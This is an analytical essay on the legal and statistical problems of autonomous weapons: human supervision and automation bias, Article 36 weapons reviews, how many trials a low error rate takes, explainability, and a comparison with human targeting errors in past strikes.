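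In the ICRC's view, technical features of this kind do not satisfy the duty by themselves. An attacker also may not use an autonomous weapon as an excuse to omit a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could carry out the attack and allow a final check of the target, the commander may have to use the drone instead.

That argument is weaker where jamming has grounded the piloted drones and the alternative is artillery. The United States notes that an autonomous system might discriminate better than artillery fire or a marked minefield, so using it could count as a precaution. That depends on the weapons being compared, but a system that hits the wrong vehicle once in a hundred strikes might well be better than shelling the whole road.

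### What supervisors can and cannot catch

Live supervision can keep a judgement current, because each careful look at the area resets *T* to zero. But how much it helps depends on how much the supervisor notices. In the countryside example, a supervisor who spots 90% of arrivals and suspends the attack each time would reduce the chance of an unnoticed arrival over six hours from 70% to 11%. One who spots half of them would reduce it only to 45%.

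Workload also limits supervision. Suppose one operator supervises 20 munitions, and each reports a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has an average of 30 seconds for each report. If a proper check takes a minute, at least half the reports go unchecked. A weapon that needs the operator's approval will hold fire on the unchecked targets, but one that the operator can only veto will attack them.

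A 2019 working paper for the CCW GGE warned that this second arrangement, often called "human on the loop", "is not a panacea". It listed three problems: people defer to machines, people lose track of the situation, and the machine makes people feel morally distant from the act.

The first two problems arose with the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal had not registered. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew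 worse because of an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew that fired had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but had little evidence apart from the machine's label. To catch such an error, a supervisor needs another source of information and enough time to consult it.

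On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. The investigation attributed the mistake largely to stress and to crew members unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The large screens in the control room did not show the aircraft's altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

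The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. More scepticism towards the machine might have helped the Patriot crew, but it probably would not have helped the *Vincennes* crew. Both crews expected an attack and had only minutes to decide. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon would often be in the same position.

### Experiments on automation bias

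Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. In an early experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it using a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, participants with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid wrongly told participants to act, they followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments contradicted the advice.

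Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how advice affects people identifying military aircraft. Participants first practised telling their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, and on average got 2.65 of five right, barely better than guessing. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system offered a suggestion after the participant answered. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

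They changed it 23% of the time overall. With AI advice, the rate was 19% among people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among those with some familiarity, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. This suggests that a little training could make operators more deferential than no training would.

The experiment also varied the description of the AI. Some participants read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. The first description raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. If operators behaved the same way, warning them that a system is unproven would do little to make them more careful.

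These results are a loose guide to how military crews would behave. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and little skill at the task, so taking advice may have been sensible. The rate of switching also includes changes to both right and wrong answers, so it does not measure how often people accepted a mistake.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to measuring that. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw a series of images and had to decide which showed enemies and which showed civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. They were again untrained, and the images were deliberately hard to remember. But the robot's advice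 contained no information, so the quality of the advice cannot explain any of the switching.

In both of the recent experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's label first, which may make independent judgement even harder. A force could measure the effect on its own crews by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many of the attacks on them the supervisors stop. The exercises would have to match the pace of a real attack and the usual number of weapons per operator, because a crew that stops nine in ten of these attacks with a minute for each may stop far fewer with ten seconds.

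## Legal reviews of new weapons and the limits of testing

Supervisors with only seconds to act depend heavily on what lawyers and engineers learned about the weapon before it entered service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to do part of that work. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

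The duty to review new weapons already exists, which is part of its appeal in the debate over autonomous weapons. A state can review a weapon without waiting for the Geneva talks, which the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes as difficult and hindered by uncertainty about concepts and technology and by geopolitical tension. How much a review can establish about a machine's judgement depends on what tests can show.

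### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 binds only the Protocol's parties, but the United States has reviewed its new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. The ICRC argues that every party to a conflict has a similar duty, because respecting international humanitarian law includes checking whether its weapons can be used lawfully. Manufacturers have no duty under the article, so a state that buys a drone abroad must review it even if the seller's government already has.

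A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it, so even a second-hand missile needs a review. Article 36 does not mention modifications, but states that conduct reviews generally examine modifications that alter what a weapon does. This practice is hard to apply to software, since an update can change which objects a weapon strikes without any change to the hardware.

It is also unclear how much of the software around a weapon belongs in the review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that programs that select targets and direct other weapons should count as autonomous weapon systems themselves. It concerns American policy, but the same gap could arise under Article 36, where a state that reviewed only the munition might never examine the program that chose the target.

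Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They need not foresee every misuse, since a soldier can commit a crime with almost any weapon. The result therefore depends heavily on how the expected use is described. The same munition might pass for use against warships on the open sea but fail for use against trucks in towns. A state could get an easy approval by describing the use narrowly, but that approval would not cover use in towns.

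A traditional review examines properties built into the weapon, such as whether a treaty bans it or whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering. It can mostly leave distinction to the soldier who will aim the weapon. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), argue that when the weapon itself performs functions governed by the rules on attack, reviewers also have to examine how well it performs them.

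### Who reviews weapons, and how much they publish

Estimates usually put the number of states with a regular review procedure at no more than about 20, while more than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The ICRC's *Australia*, an account of a regional seminar on new weapons, quotes a legal adviser who named only Australia and New Zealand as Asia-Pacific states known to carry out reviews. Others may do so without announcing it, because Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews and no international body checks them.

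Australia has tried to get states to compare their methods. Its defence force convened a meeting on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and another in April 2024. Experts from eight states attended the second (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). That August, Australia submitted a working paper on the meetings to the Geneva talks, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Government experts presented their countries' practices at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

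States can share their review methods more easily than their results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the American review for autonomous systems. They have a plausible reason for secrecy, since a good review lists the conditions in which the weapon fails, and an enemy could use that list. But a state could publish its requirements and the number of trials without publishing the failures.

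### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

Customary law bans some weapons outright as indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen factory within it, however careful the crew was.

Even an accurate weapon can be used indiscriminately, as when a soldier fires a rifle blindly through the wall of an apartment block. In a review under Article 36, a state can reject a weapon such as the V-2, which was too inaccurate to aim at a specific military target. The review can't stop a soldier from misusing an accurate weapon, though the reviewers can attach instructions for its use.

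Most autonomous weapons fall between these examples, because how well they discriminate depends on where they are. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances" of its use. On a narrower reading of the prohibition, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has no realistic lawful use. A munition that reliably recognises warships at sea but confuses them with ferries in harbours would fail the ICRC's test if its expected use included harbours, but it would pass the narrower one. If the state confined the munition to the open sea and its navy respected the limit, the munition would pass both tests.

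### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that uses a camera and a trained neural network to find self-propelled howitzers. The reviewers start by defining which howitzers it will be used against, in what terrain and weather, for how long, and with or without a radio link. They should do this before the engineers collect training data, because the data will determine where the munition works. *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), a SIPRI study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, recommended starting reviews as early as possible and giving the lawyers technical training.

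Next, lawyers and engineers turn the legal rules into measurable requirements. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and no treaty sets real ones.

| Rule | Requirement | How the reviewers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The software flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles as howitzers | Trials with buses, tractors, lorries and building machinery |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 95% of munitions land within 3 metres of the aim point | Firing on a test range |
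| Precautions | The munition breaks off in 99% of cases when a civilian vehicle comes within 50 metres of the target | Staged approaches at different speeds and angles |
| Proportionality | The commander judges the expected harm before launch | Examination of the instructions and training, since no trial can measure "excessive" |

A review can also identify a judgement that the machine will not make, and check that a particular person has been assigned to make it and given the information and time to do so. This use, shown in the last row, has little to do with testing.

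The trials need scenes that the engineers did not use for training. They also need plenty of civilian vehicles, which the published recognition experiments mostly lacked. Separate results for each kind of terrain and weather are more useful than one average, which can hide a bad result in snow.

After the trials, the reviewers set conditions. If the munition met the requirements on dry ground but not in snow, they could approve it for snow-free ground only. Commanders would then need to learn of that restriction from the manual or, better, have software that prevents the munition from arming in snow.

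A weapon needs another legal review after engineers retrain its neural network. Adding winter pictures to the training data may correct the network's errors in snow but make it worse at telling howitzers from cranes, so the engineers have to repeat the old trials as well as run new ones. Changing the camera or using the weapon in another country could also justify a new review, even if the network stays the same.

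Repeated testing can make a version of the software look better than it is. Suppose each version has a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 and reviewers test it on 1,000 pictures. Each version then has a 37% chance of making no errors. If engineers try five versions, and the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 90%. The army might then field that version in the mistaken belief that it is better than the others. A final test on new pictures would remove the advantage that version gained by luck.

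A weapon that keeps learning after launch is harder to approve, because the software it strikes with is no longer what the reviewers tested. The simplest condition for approval is to freeze the software before each mission.

### How many trials a low error rate takes

Let *p* be the chance of a wrong strike in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no wrong strikes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

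(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a wrong strike | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5%, or about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the munition flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles, the army therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials, and if two occur, about 63,000. If each trial were a ten-minute flight past one vehicle, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of flying day and night. Those trials would cover one set of conditions. To get the same assurance separately for snow, fog, dusk and towns, the army would need about 30,000 more error-free trials for each.

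In the earlier example of an area with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, a weapon with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag, on average, about 0.1 civilian vehicles alongside 19 military ones. About 0.5% of its targets would then be civilian, compared with about a third at a false positive rate of 1%.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. The test can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A weapon with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 clean trials. To pass about three times in four, its rate would have to be a tenth of the maximum. Manufacturers will therefore want either a weaker requirement or a cheaper kind of trial.

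Simulation is a cheaper way to test, since a computer can run 30,000 scenes overnight. But those trials measure performance in the simulator. If its artificial fog scatters light differently from real fog, all 30,000 results contain the same error, and more runs will not reveal it. Engineers can compare a sample of simulated scenes with real flights, but the number of flights limits that comparison.

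### Dependent cases and an enemy who adapts

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the conditions of use. Suppose the army collects its 30,000 trials in 300 flights past 100 vehicles each. The vehicles on one flight share the weather, the light and the camera, so if the software handles one correctly it will probably handle the next. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

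1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 100 and a modest *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, and the 30,000 trials are worth about 2,750 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If every vehicle on a flight stood or fell together, the trials would be worth only 300, and the bound would be 1 in 100.

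Battlefield errors come in groups because every copy of the munition runs the same network. If sunlight on a wet bus of one model makes the network classify it as a howitzer, every copy will make that error while those conditions last. An average of one error in 10,000 could mean either rare, scattered mistakes or a hundred on one road in one day and then none for years. Someone who can recall the munitions may be able to limit such a cluster, but only if reports of the first strikes arrive quickly.

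The average is even less useful when an enemy is trying to make the munition fail. Suppose an arrangement of netting and hot metal causes a failure, and occurs by chance in one scene in 100,000. Random trials will probably miss it, but an enemy who discovers it, perhaps by experimenting on a captured munition, can reproduce it every day. The enemy might use it to hide howitzers, or to draw strikes onto civilian vehicles and blame the attacker. The second use would be illegal, but the designers can't rely on the enemy to obey the law.

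American policy has recognised this danger since the original 2012 directive. The directive's list of causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. Counting trials without failure measures reliability, but a weapon can be extremely reliable without being at all robust.

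Testers can hire a team to look for weaknesses by trying to fool the munition. This is probably a better use of the last thousand test flights than another thousand random scenes. But it produces a list of weaknesses rather than an error rate. If the team finds none in a month, an enemy could still find some, since it may have years to look.

### What error rate the law would accept

No treaty sets a numerical limit on how often an autonomous weapon may strike the wrong object, but states have agreed on maximum failure rates for other devices. The 1996 protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days. Testers would need about 3,000 mines in a row to pass to show that the second limit is met, according to the 3/*n* rule. Such a test is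 feasible for a cheap device with a timer.

States can write numerical limits into the law of weapons, as they did for mines, but the mine standard does not provide a number for target recognition. A mine's timer has a single function and works much the same in a field as in a town, whereas the harm from a given rate of recognition errors depends on how many civilians are nearby.

Lawyers could approach the problem through individual fault and treat a low error rate like a soldier's honest mistake. A soldier who mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, after doing everything feasible to check, has not deliberately attacked civilians. But, as with missed surrenders, the army knows the error rate beforehand. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, an army that expects to examine ten million civilian vehicles in a war should expect about 1,000 wrong strikes.

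Another approach would count expected errors as part of the civilian harm in the proportionality assessment. If a mission is expected to produce 0.1 wrong strikes, each on a vehicle with four people inside, the commander would add 0.4 people to the forecast of civilian harm. An advantage is that the error rate would matter more where more civilians are present. But the proportionality rule covers only incidental harm, and a vehicle that the weapon selects by mistake is the target itself. The calculation is therefore a doubtful legal defence, although it is a sensible precaution for planners.

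The ICRC's position is that every possible strike must be lawful, which seems to rule out any accepted rate of unlawful strikes. Taken literally, this standard would be hard for any weapon to meet, because no finite number of trials can show that the rate is zero. The position makes more sense as a reason to confine such weapons to places without civilians.

### Explainability

The ICRC argues that users who cannot "understand, predict or explain" an opaque weapon's output cannot direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. In its view, using such a weapon would be tantamount to firing blind, and the weapon would be indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is especially concerned about systems whose functioning changes through learning after an attack has begun, and about complex swarms whose joint behaviour users can forecast only as probabilities. It wants a treaty to ban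 weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Defenders of opaque weapons reply that the law requires someone to be able to direct a weapon, but doesn't require anyone to be able to explain how it works. Armies have relied on mine-detection dogs without knowing exactly which molecules they smell, because handlers had measured how often the dogs were right. Artillery crews also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place. A strict duty to explain could even lead to more deaths. If an explainable munition struck one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and an opaque one struck one in 10,000, choosing the explainable munition would mean ten times as many wrong strikes.

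That reply works only if the measured rate holds in battle. Suppose two munitions have each passed 30,000 trials without error. Engineers can show that one responds only to a radio signal that a particular military radar emits. Nobody knows which features of an image the other responds to. It may have learned the shape of a howitzer, or the muddy tracks around every howitzer in the training data. In a country full of muddy farm tracks, there is still a reason to trust the first munition, but the second needs new trials.

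Explanation therefore matters as evidence of how a system will behave in untested conditions. This supports the ICRC's position more strongly on land, where conditions vary and the enemy adapts, than on the open sea. It doesn't establish that every opaque system is indiscriminate by nature under existing law. An opaque munition with a good record can be directed at a military objective, in the ordinary sense of the words, if its surroundings closely match those of its trials. The ICRC's case is much stronger for systems that learn during an attack, because their record comes from an earlier version, and for swarms, because trials of single drones provide little evidence of how a hundred drones will react to one another.

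A legal duty to explain would also need a standard for explanations. Software can highlight the parts of an image that seem to have most influenced a classification, but a plausible explanation may not reflect the real cause. Reviewers could test an explanation by asking engineers to use it to predict where the munition will fail in a set of new scenes. If the engineers predict no better with the explanation than without it, it has added nothing to the review.

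### British and American policy in 2026

Policies on human control use phrases that reviewers would struggle to turn into measurements. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy issued in November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain and Australia must also hold Article 36 reviews because they are parties to Additional Protocol I. The policies add a standard for human involvement, but someone still has to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

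The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets American policy on the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, and of guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not require a person to approve every strike. Some kinds of autonomous weapon need two extra rounds of senior review, one before entering the acquisition process and one before use, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website. The directive requires new testing if a system's operation changes, for instance through machine learning.

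The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and asks for standard test methods within 120 days, but it also calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A programme manager who is behind schedule could easily regard 30,000 trials as such a barrier. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter published by his office against any revision that shortens testing or reduces safeguards.

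Congress has considered putting the review process into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing it alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, a modest form of explainability. It would also require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that weapons work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

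The Senate bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter statistically because they are more common than wrong strikes. If a munition nearly struck 20 civilian vehicles for each one it hit, a few thousand missions might reveal a weakness that no affordable number of trials would have found. The armed forces would have to notice and report the near misses, including those in which an operator stopped the attack before anyone was hurt.

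## How human judgement compares, and the record in war

Trials can measure how often a weapon strikes the wrong target, but they cannot show whether that is too often. One way to judge this is to compare the weapon with the soldiers it would replace. Soldiers also attack the wrong people, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine that did so less often would save civilian lives, even if it still made many mistakes.

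### The argument that machines would do better

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives the best-known version of this argument. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while someone's identity is uncertain. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could carry sensors that soldiers lack and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Designers could also leave out the human habit of fitting new information to what one already expects, which Arkin partly blames for the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter crimes by reporting them.

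The point about holding fire is probably the strongest. The earlier formula for a striking threshold gave holding fire a value of zero, but for a soldier it can be fatal if the other person is about to attack. Let *L* be the loss from holding fire on a real attacker. The threshold then falls from *C* / (*B* + *C*) to

*C* / (*B* + *L* + *C*).

If *C* is nine times *B*, a robot whose *L* is zero would need to be 90% sure before firing. A soldier whose *L* is eight times *B* would fire when only 50% sure, even if both judged the odds equally well. The robot's advantage shrinks if it is guarding soldiers, because their lives then count towards *L*.

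Arkin also cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. But the report defined mistreatment as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, so it is only indirect evidence about unlawful killing.

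The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, adds practical examples. Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, so soldiers who are ambushed do not have to shoot back at once. Microphones and computers can locate the source of gunfire in less than a second. Guns that intercept mortar shells give a commander time to consider a response. The paper also cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

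In most of these examples a person still chooses the target, and a laser-guided bomb will accurately hit the wrong house if that person chooses it. The examples are good evidence that precision and information can reduce civilian harm, but weak evidence that machines judge targets well.

Supporters disagree about what should follow from the argument. Arkin wrote in IEEE Spectrum that robots that behave better than soldiers are not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency, and he expected them to take considerable time even for narrow situations in wars between states. He favoured a moratorium for now in Communications of the ACM, and did not rule out a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian casualties. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that a ban or heavy regulation would be counterproductive, because experienced operators who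 know the law could use these weapons to apply force more ethically.

### How often people misidentify targets

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined the human record in US military operations. In one case from Kunar, Afghanistan, in May 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked daily for a week saw a group who seemed to be digging a fighting position on a ridge. One appeared to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore the headscarves the soldiers expected of women. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves.

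*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) is based on 1,311 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war in Iraq and Syria, which Khan obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. The New York Times visited the sites of 60 of these incidents and about three dozen others, and checked survivors' accounts against wreckage, death certificates and hospital records.

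Khan and Anand Gopal had earlier investigated nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq, according to Common Dreams (2017). Khan discussed the causes of the deaths in ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017).

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| CNA's analysis of US operations in Afghanistan | Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties from US forces |
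| Pentagon assessments for Iraq and Syria | Misidentification played a part in 4% of cases |
| Site visits in Khan's 2021 investigation | Misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, with nearly a third of the casualties |
| Khan and Gopal's site visits in northern Iraq | One in five strikes killed civilians, and about half of those incidents probably resulted from poor or outdated intelligence |

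The gap between 4% and 17% probably reflects how the Pentagon investigated. Its assessors interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and a reviewer who watches the same video as the original crew can easily repeat their mistake. But the newspaper's sites were not a random sample, so 17% is not an estimate for the whole war.

If misidentification causes half of civilian casualties, a machine that never misidentified anyone could prevent at most half of them. At the sites Khan describes, failing to notice civilians near the target was more common than misidentification and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Analysts sometimes checked for civilians using as little as 11 seconds of video. Software could watch for longer without getting tired, though it would still miss people indoors.

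None of these sources gives the human equivalent of a false positive rate, because nobody counted the civilians soldiers saw and correctly left alone. The nearest figure comes from northern Iraq. If one strike in five killed civilians and bad intelligence caused half of those incidents, then about one strike in ten probably killed civilians because of bad intelligence. A machine given the same intelligence might do no better.

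### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired for half an hour at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew thought they were attacking an insurgent-held building about 400 metres away. According to CENTCOM (2016), the American command responsible for the region, investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment. They also found that fatigue had contributed.

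CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* adds that the hospital roughly matched the description of the intended target. The military had the hospital's correct location in a no-strike database that the crew could not readily access. MSF (Doctors Without Borders) began alerting American officials about 11 minutes into the attack, and the message took another 19 minutes to reach the ground commander, who stopped the firing. The investigation found at least 30 deaths, while MSF counts 42, including 14 of its staff.

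An automatic check of the aim point against the no-strike list might have prevented the attack, and the military later loaded the list onto its aircraft. A crewed aircraft can use this check as easily as an autonomous one. A weapon that searched for a building by its description could have made the same mistake as the crew. If it had no radio link, nobody could have stopped it after 30 minutes.

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after an attack at the city's airport killed 13 Americans. A team in Qatar followed a man for eight hours, believing he was planning another attack. He was an aid worker, according to CBS News, and the drone strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force inspector general interviewed 29 people, 22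 of them directly involved.

The inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). The review found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) also cites a lack of high-resolution video as a factor. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much each factor mattered.

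The team in Qatar was in no physical danger, although it feared for the troops at the airport, and it had hours to watch. Removing the risk to the person who fires is therefore not enough to prevent such mistakes. CNA's comparison of aircraft in Afghanistan also supports this conclusion, because drones had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft even though drone crews do not risk their lives. CNA attributed this partly to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. Before a 2010 strike that caused 23 civilian casualties, video analysts told a drone crew that children were present, but the warning never reached the troops who decided on the strike.

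The tenfold difference does not isolate the effect of fear, because drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of mission. But it is a reason not to judge a weapon only by its sensors and freedom from fear. CNA (2024) later analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified four types of failure: poor communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, biased or false assumptions, and neglect of ways to reduce the harm. Replacing the person who fires would leave many of these failures in place. For example, if a headquarters wrongly decides that a car contains a bomb, an autonomous weapon may only be more reliable at finding that car.

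Human judgement can also improve. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and planned alternatives to heavy weapons, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. The forces caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to their missions. A machine might therefore outperform the soldiers of 2008 but not soldiers who use these methods.

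### Reports from Libya, Ukraine and Iran

There is much less field evidence about machines. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Le Poidevin (2026) names Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza among the conflicts in which forces have used "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons". That phrase usually implies that a person still selects the target, as people reportedly did when using Lavender's recommendations.

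The most famous possible case of a weapon choosing to attack people by itself is the Kargu-2 in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that operators had programmed these systems to attack without a data link. But it also described the troops as "remotely engaged", which could mean that people were in control, and it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. The report documents the weapon's presence in Libya but leaves open whether any machine selected a target. The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator pressing a button.

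In Ukraine, both sides use terminal guidance, in which the operator picks a target on the video feed and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The drone can then hit the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person selects the target, this falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could also search for and select targets by itself. This is one side's account of an enemy weapon, and it doesn't prove how Russia used the drone in any particular strike. Manufacturers' hit rates count destroyed targets but not civilians attacked by mistake, so they don't show how well the drones distinguish civilians from lawful targets.

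News reports have linked Maven, which ranks possible targets, to the American strikes on Iran in 2026. It is described as a decision-support system, with people approving the strikes. Early reports did not establish whether software had any part in selecting the school in Minab as a target. None of the three wars has produced a count of wrong strikes by weapons that chose their own targets, so their error rate can't be compared with that of soldiers.

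### Why a lower average error rate is not enough

Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a day. If each strike by its soldiers has an independent 1% chance of error, they make one wrong strike a day on average, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in ten million. Now suppose a fleet of identical machines makes the same number of strikes. It makes no errors on most days, but on one day in 100, some combination of light and dust triggers a shared fault, and half of the fleet's strikes are wrong. The machines average only half a wrong strike a day, but about every three months they attack 50 wrong targets in one day.

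Shared faults are also easier to stop. If someone noticed the pattern after five wrong strikes and grounded the fleet, the average would fall to 0.05 wrong strikes a day, a twentieth of the soldiers' rate. That requires fast and honest reports from the ground, which were rare in the American air war in Iraq and Syria. Human errors are not fully independent either, since one wrong intelligence report can mislead a whole headquarters.

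A lower error rate can also encourage more strikes. If machines halved the rate but were so cheap that an army struck three times as often, wrong strikes would rise by 50%. Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's 2018 study, told Khan that the military had already used precision weapons to make attacks it might not have been able to make before, not to lower the risk to civilians. Wrong strikes could instead fall if accurate machines replaced heavy bombing, so a forecast has to include how an army would use the weapon.

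People and machines may also endanger different civilians. Frightened soldiers might shoot a driver who approaches a checkpoint too fast, while software might attack people whose tools look like guns. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical small armed drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, which puts cleaners and secretaries most at risk. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten drivers and the drone would wrongly kill six cleaners, using the drone would save four lives overall, but the cleaners would have been safer with the soldiers.

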